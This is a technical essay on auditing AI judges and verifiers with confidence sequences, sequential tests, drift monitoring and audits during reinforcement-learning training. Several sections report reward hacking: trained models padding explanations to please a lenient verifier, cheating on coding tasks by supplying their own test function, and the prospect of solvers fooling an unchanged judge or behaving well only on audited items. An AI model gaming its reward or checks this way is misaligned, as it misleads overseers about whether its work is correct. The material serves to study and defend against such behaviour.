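An auditor who recalculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound after every check, and stops as soon as it drops below 1%, can stop at 299 checks with no flaws, 473 with one, or 628 with two. If the true false-acceptance share is exactly 1%, the cumulative risk of a false claim is 5% by 299 checks, 7.6% by 473 and 9.3% by 628. With enough further checks it approaches 100%, because random swings in the observed rate eventually exceed any margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

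Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of an AI agent and recalculated a 95% Wald interval after each of up to 3,000 episodes. The interval contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which allows for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%.

This mistake appears in published procedures. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, by Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, measures how well a language model agrees with people about which documents are relevant to a search. Its procedure recalculates a Wald interval after every human label and stops once the margin is 0.05 or less. In an audit of step grades, where about 1% of acceptances are wrong, this rule would usually stop almost at once unless it also set a minimum sample size, because a sample without errors has a Wald margin of zero.

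Monitoring systems have the same problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common way of monitoring an AI judge, repeating a significance test at the 5% level on recent data whenever a new observation arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

### Betting against an error rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from a game in which a statistician bets repeatedly against a candidate value of the unknown rate, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were true. Winning a lot of money is evidence that the candidate is wrong.

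To get an upper bound on the false-acceptance share, the auditor picks a candidate rate *p*₀, starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each check that the step will be sound. A bet of size *b* multiplies the money by

1 + *bp*₀ if the step is sound, and 1 − *b*(1 − *p*₀) if it is flawed.

If the true rate is *p*₀, the average multiplier is

(1 − *p*₀)(1 + *bp*₀) + *p*₀(1 − *b*(1 − *p*₀)) = 1.

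If the true rate is higher, the average amount of money is below 1 unit. The auditor may change *b* after each result, but no betting strategy can raise the average above 1 unit.

If the auditor stops playing on reaching 20 units, the average is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939. The auditor can therefore look after every check, rule out *p*₀ once the money reaches 20, and make a mistake in at most 5% of audits. Playing a separate game against each candidate rate gives an upper bound at every moment, which is the highest rate not yet ruled out. The extra games don't raise the 5% limit on mistakes, because the bound can be too low only if the auditor reaches 20 units in the game against the true rate.

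For example, an auditor who expects a rate of about 1% and wants to rule out 2% can use *b* = 0.51. Each sound step then increases the money by about 1%, and each flawed step halves it. Reaching 20 units takes 296 checks if there are no flaws, and each flaw adds about 69 checks. A single planned look needs only 149 clean checks to rule out 2%. In the running example, where the true rate is 1%, the betting auditor rules out 2% within 600 checks in about 37% of audits, and can keep checking after that. A Clopper–Pearson bound calculated once, after 600 checks, rules out 2% in about 61% of audits.

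The upper bounds after 600 checks also show the price of being able to look at any time.

| Errors found in 600 checks | Clopper–Pearson, one planned look | Bets suited to a 1% rate | Money split between two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 1.49% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 1.29% | 1.78% | 1.94% |
| 6 | 1.96% | 2.34% | 2.53% |

In the last column, the auditor puts half the money on the bets suited to a 1% rate and stakes all of the other half on each next step being sound, so the first flaw loses that half. This gives a much better bound for a clean sample and a slightly worse one otherwise. The auditor must choose the strategy before the audit, or at least each bet before seeing its result.

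The odds are fair only if the next check has the same chance of finding a flaw whatever the earlier checks found. Ameur and colleagues warn that clustered tasks and updates to the system break this condition. An auditor who draws whole solutions should therefore bet once per solution. Drawing without replacement from a finished batch of *N* steps also changes the odds slightly. After *t* checks with *k* flaws, the candidate rate for the remaining steps is (*Np*₀ − *k*)/(*N* − *t*). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend the method to this case.

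### Wald's sequential test

A developer who only needs to accept or reject a batch can use Wald's sequential test, which compares two rates chosen in advance. If 1% false acceptances would be acceptable and 2% would not, the test follows the ratio of the probabilities of the results under the two rates:

(0.01/0.02)ᵏ × (0.99/0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of flaws in *n* checks. This ratio is exactly the auditor's money in the game against 2%. The auditor accepts the batch when the ratio reaches an upper limit and rejects it when the ratio falls to a lower one. Wald set the limits at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted risk of accepting a batch at the worse rate and β the permitted risk of rejecting one at the better rate. With both risks at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Rounding them to 20 and 1/20 guarantees both risks by Ville's inequality.

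With these limits, the test takes an average of about 880 checks if the true rate is 1% and about 750 if it is 2%. A single-sample plan with the same risks needs about 1,570. The test's average is highest when the true rate is around 1.4%, where the checks favor neither hypothesis on average, but at roughly 1,400 it is still below the single-sample figure. Individual audits can run much longer, so the auditor needs either a budget well above the average or a rule for withholding the batch if the budget runs out.

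### Letting past results set the audit rate

A confidence sequence remains valid even if past results influence which items people check next, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* relies on this property. Its method audits at a uniform rate until it has 30 human labels. It then uses past labels to estimate how much human verdicts vary for each kind of item, and sets the audit probabilities in proportion to that spread, subject to a minimum. The method uses the terms of the augmented inverse-probability estimator as the payoffs in the betting game.

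The researchers used it to estimate how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with people's choices between chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. The agreement rate was about 62%. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach a confidence sequence of width 0.10. The best competing method, the robust mixture of Li, Zrnic and Candès adapted for repeated looks, needed about 1,100.

Only part of the saving comes from the adaptive rate. In a simulation that kept everything else the same, the learned rate used 10.4% fewer labels than a uniform one. Auditing items on which the AI judges disagreed did much worse than uniform auditing, probably because disagreement between judges predicted the variation in human verdicts poorly. Sfyraki and Wang prove that if the audit rate cannot depend on the current item, their adaptive rule settles at the highest constant rate the budget allows.

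These savings may not carry over to a false-acceptance share near 1%, for which an interval of width 0.10 is too wide to be useful. Low audit probabilities also slow the betting. A flaw found on a rarely audited step carries a large weight, so the auditor must keep every bet small enough that one such flaw cannot lose more money than the auditor has. If the minimum audit probability is 1 in 600, bets on the weighted results can be only about 1/600 of the money.

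### Old error rates and new material

An audit applies to the judge, the solver and the mix of problems that produced the grades. Developers often measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them to correct later results, assuming the rates are fixed. Ameur and colleagues derive the bias this causes.

In the Rogan–Gladen formula, let *s* and *r* now be the shares of flawed and sound steps that the judge rejects, and *p* the true share of new steps that are flawed. With the old rates *s*₀ and *r*₀, the formula gives (*sp* + *r*(1 − *p*) − *r*₀)/(*s*₀ − *r*₀). Subtracting *p* leaves a bias of

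[*p*(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*r* − *r*₀)] / (*s*₀ − *r*₀).

The bias is zero if neither rate has changed, or if the two changes happen to cancel out. A larger batch doesn't reduce it.

In the running example, *s*₀ is 90.9%, *r*₀ is 1.1% and *p* is 9.9%. Suppose the next batch has just as many flawed steps, but they are subtler and the judge rejects only 70% of them. The judge's rejection rate falls from 10% to 7.9%, and the corrected estimate of the share of flawed steps is 7.6%. The solver appears to have improved when it has not. The false-acceptance share has risen from 1% to 3.2%.

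Real judges can vary by more than this with the type of material. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert labels on AI agents' attempts at web tasks. Three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it does not show length alone caused the drop. The figures measure false rejections, not false acceptances.

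Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the judge may not help. The vote improves accuracy on items the judge gets right more than half the time, but reduces it on items the judge usually gets wrong. Measuring separate error rates for each type of material takes many labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with 48 types of attempt, even 4,800 labels gave enough data for only about 80% of the new material. The estimates were wrong by 7.7 percentage points on average, while a random audit of 12% of the new attempts was wrong by about 2 points.

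### Selecting and training on the judge's verdicts

The population also changes when a developer acts on the grades. Suppose a solver writes 64 solutions to each problem, 1% of all solutions contain a trick that earns the judge's highest score, and the developer keeps the top-scoring solution. At least one of the 64 contains the trick 47% of the time, so 47% of the selected solutions are flawed. A random audit of everything the solver wrote would correctly report 1%, but that is the wrong figure for someone using the selected solutions, so the auditor should sample from those instead.

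Training can concentrate errors more gradually. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when training on an automatic verifier raises the share of wrong responses among those it accepts. Accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they already are, so a larger share adds to the pressure for further growth. A change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors even more. For example, once a solver has learned the style of a complete proof, a convincing false proof may be easier for it to write than a true one. This second effect can instead reduce the share of errors.

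The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start can therefore matter a great deal. In a simple simulated system, reward and correctness both rose when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used audits of a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% of responses to test prompts were correct. The task made it unusually easy to pass the verifier with a wrong answer, so these figures don't predict what would happen with an ordinary judge.

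Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal such errors. The same verifier produces the same rewards and updates whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Evidence about correctness has to come from outside the verifier, for example from human checks.

Some kinds of judge error do more harm in training than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Language models explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and the program identified which features of the request had determined the decision. One lenient verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize explanations for also citing irrelevant ones.

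Training against this verifier taught a model to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The reported reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

Before training, the team measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. Verifiers that ranked explanations nearly correctly did little harm, even if their scores were too high or too low. Among verifiers that ranked badly, lenient ones did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones when the same amount of ranking error reached the updates. A language-model judge did no measurable harm in the one run that used it. An auditor of step grades could run a similar test by pairing sound and flawed versions of a step and counting how often the judge scores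 the flawed one higher.

The evidence is limited to models of up to 4 billion parameters and essentially one family of tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the lenient verifier in ten further runs using different software and models. In all ten, the true reward ended lower than in the exact-reward control, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. They could not explain why the gap was smaller. Training on real policies was uninformative because the task was too easy.

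### When to audit again

When a new judge model, prompt or acceptance threshold requires a new audit, the human verdicts on the old steps are still correct. The auditor can therefore run the new judge on those steps and compare its grades with the human verdicts, provided nobody used the steps to tune it. A sample of only the steps that the old judge accepted is not enough, because it omits those that the old judge rejected and the new one accepts.

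A provider may also change a judge without announcing it. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. Because the items and their labels stay the same, a shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge. A statistical test framed as a betting game raises an alarm when the shift is large enough. In tests with a real change of model version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter judge prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

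Anchors contain none of the solver's new work, so they cannot detect whether the solver has learned to fool an unchanged judge. Each new version of the solver and each new source of problems therefore needs a fresh random sample of the solver's output.

Repeating audits also raises the chance of an error. If each of 20 audits has a 5% chance of setting its bound too low, the chance that at least one does is 64%. To limit the total to 5% over any number of audits, the auditor can give audit number *k* a risk of 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The tenth audit would then need 766 clean checks to support a 1% bound, compared with 299 if it were the only audit. A developer who cares only about the current version can keep the 5% risk for each audit and state that it applies to each one separately.

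Some warning signs justify a higher audit rate before the next planned audit:

- The judge accepts more steps, but the share of correct final answers doesn't rise.
- Solutions change in form. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the number of cited features moved outside the range of all other runs within the first third of training, while the length of the explanations stayed ordinary.
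- A second grader, or the old version of the judge, starts to disagree with the current one more often.

Li raises the rate automatically as evidence builds up in a game that bets on a decline in quality:

audit rate = floor + (maximum − floor) × money/(money needed for an alarm).

Li's maximum is 100%, which is possible when the careful check is another AI system. With human checkers, a minimum of 1 in 300 and a maximum of 1 in 100 might be more realistic. The rate would then rise to 1 in 200 once the money was a quarter of the way to an alarm. This rule increases the work gradually, whereas Dodge's continuous sampling plans switch to checking everything after one bad item. The auditor may use only past results to set the rate. Li found that the rule did no better than a fixed rate with the same total budget when the decline in quality was very faint.

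The choice of steps to check must stay unpredictable. The safest order is to store the grades, generate the random numbers, and only then tell anyone which steps people will check. If the auditor always checked the first solution in each batch, training could teach the solver to be careful only on that solution. Nothing in the solver's or judge's input, such as a label in the prompt, should distinguish audited solutions from the others.

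### Whether audits can deter a trained solver

Economists use a simple condition to decide how often to inspect tax returns or train tickets, and it might seem to apply to solvers. Suppose an undetected flawed step earns *g* more than the honest alternative. If an audit happens with probability *a* and costs the solver *L* when it finds the flaw, the flawed step changes the expected reward by *g* − *aL*. Cheating doesn't pay if

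*aL* > *g*.

With an audit rate of 1 in 300, the penalty must be more than 300 times the gain. If the human checkers catch only 80% of flaws, it must be more than 375 times the gain.

The condition applies to someone who knows the odds and weighs them, whereas a solver in training learns only from the rewards it receives. In the earlier example of 20 flawed steps that the judge always accepts, an audit of 1 in 300 steps usually checks none of them, so the solver receives 20 rewards for the trick and no penalty. When a penalty does occur, a single update has to undo the effect of many such batches.

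Common training methods also limit the effect of any one penalty. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the solver writes several responses to each problem, and the method scores each one against the group's average. Many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this division, no response in a group of *K* can score below −(*K* − 1)/√*K*. For a group of 16, the limit is −3.75, whether the penalty is 300 or 3,000 times the gain. Such an extreme penalty also pushes every other response in the group towards +0.25, including flawed ones that nobody audited.

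Li and colleagues tested audits on models that had learned to cheat on programming problems by supplying their own test function. A response that passed the tests earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a response that an audit caught cheating received −2.5. Cheating therefore earned 3 more than an honest failure, and getting caught lowered the reward by 6. Random audits of a third of the accepted responses gave an expected loss of 2, less than the gain from cheating. Cheating ended at 46% to 56% of responses, about the same as the 53% without audits.

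In another test, the penalty of −11.5 raised the loss from getting caught to 15. With 40% of accepted responses audited, the expected loss was 6, twice the gain, which met the condition but did not reliably stop the cheating. Cheating continued in both runs that audited whole groups of responses. Auditing responses individually stopped it in one run, but in the other the cheating rate ended at 13.7%.

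Targeted audits worked where random audits had failed. Li and colleagues audited whole groups of responses, starting with the groups in which the fewest had passed, because a cheating response gains most when the rest of its group fails. With the original penalty of −2.5 and one-third of accepted responses still audited, cheating fell to nearly zero in all three runs. These runs used about half as many audits as the random design because fewer responses passed once cheating declined. At an audit rate of 10%, targeted audits failed too.

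The audits in these experiments were automatic and treated as error-free, and the audit rates that worked were far above 1 in 300. Human spot-checks alone are therefore unlikely to deter a solver through training. The condition may apply to a model that knows about the audits and reasons about them, but these experiments did not test that. Targeted audits, like checks of only the doubtful grades, can't estimate the false-acceptance share, so the auditor needs a separate random sample for the bound.

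### Correcting the reward with audited labels

Instead of deterring flaws, a developer can use the audited labels to make the reward correct on average. Let *R* be the judge's reward for a step, 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let *z* be the reward that a correct verdict would give. Applied to a single step, the augmented inverse-probability estimator gives the corrected reward

*R* + (ξ/π)(*z* − *R*),

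where ξ is again 1 for a checked step and 0 otherwise, and π is the audit probability. The corrected reward averages *z*. An accepted step that nobody checks keeps its reward of 1. At an audit rate of 1 in 300, a step that the checker finds flawed receives 1 − 300 = −299, which makes up for the 299 similar steps that escaped.

The correction adds variance, again 299 for each flawed accepted step and none for a sound one. In the running example, where 1% of accepted steps are flawed, the added variance averages 2.99. The correct rewards have a variance of only 0.0099, so the correction multiplies the variance by about 300. Auditing a quarter of the accepted steps would add only 0.03 but require 45,000 checks.

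Li and colleagues found that such noise hurts learning even at high audit rates. In an arithmetic task with 28% of accepted answers audited, a correction of this kind brought cheating below 1%, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with the targeted audits. Auditing every accepted answer brought results within about two points of the targeted audits, so the correction's target was not the problem. When they also divided by each group's standard deviation, 19% of responses still involved cheating at the end of the run, because the limit on negative scores removed most of the correction.

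Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct rewards using the verifier's overall error rates instead of individual audited labels. If the judge accepts a flawed step with probability *u* and rejects a sound one with probability *v*, the reward

(*R* − *u*)/(1 − *u* − *v*)

averages 1 for sound steps and 0 for flawed ones. In the running example, *u* is 9.1% and *v* is 1.1%, so every accepted step earns 1.01 and every rejected step −0.10. This adds almost no noise, and Cai and colleagues report that their corrections improved training with both artificial and real verifier errors. But the formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss every flawed step. A trick that the judge always accepts still earns 1.01 each time, whereas an audited label can at least penalise the trick when a checker happens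 to find it.
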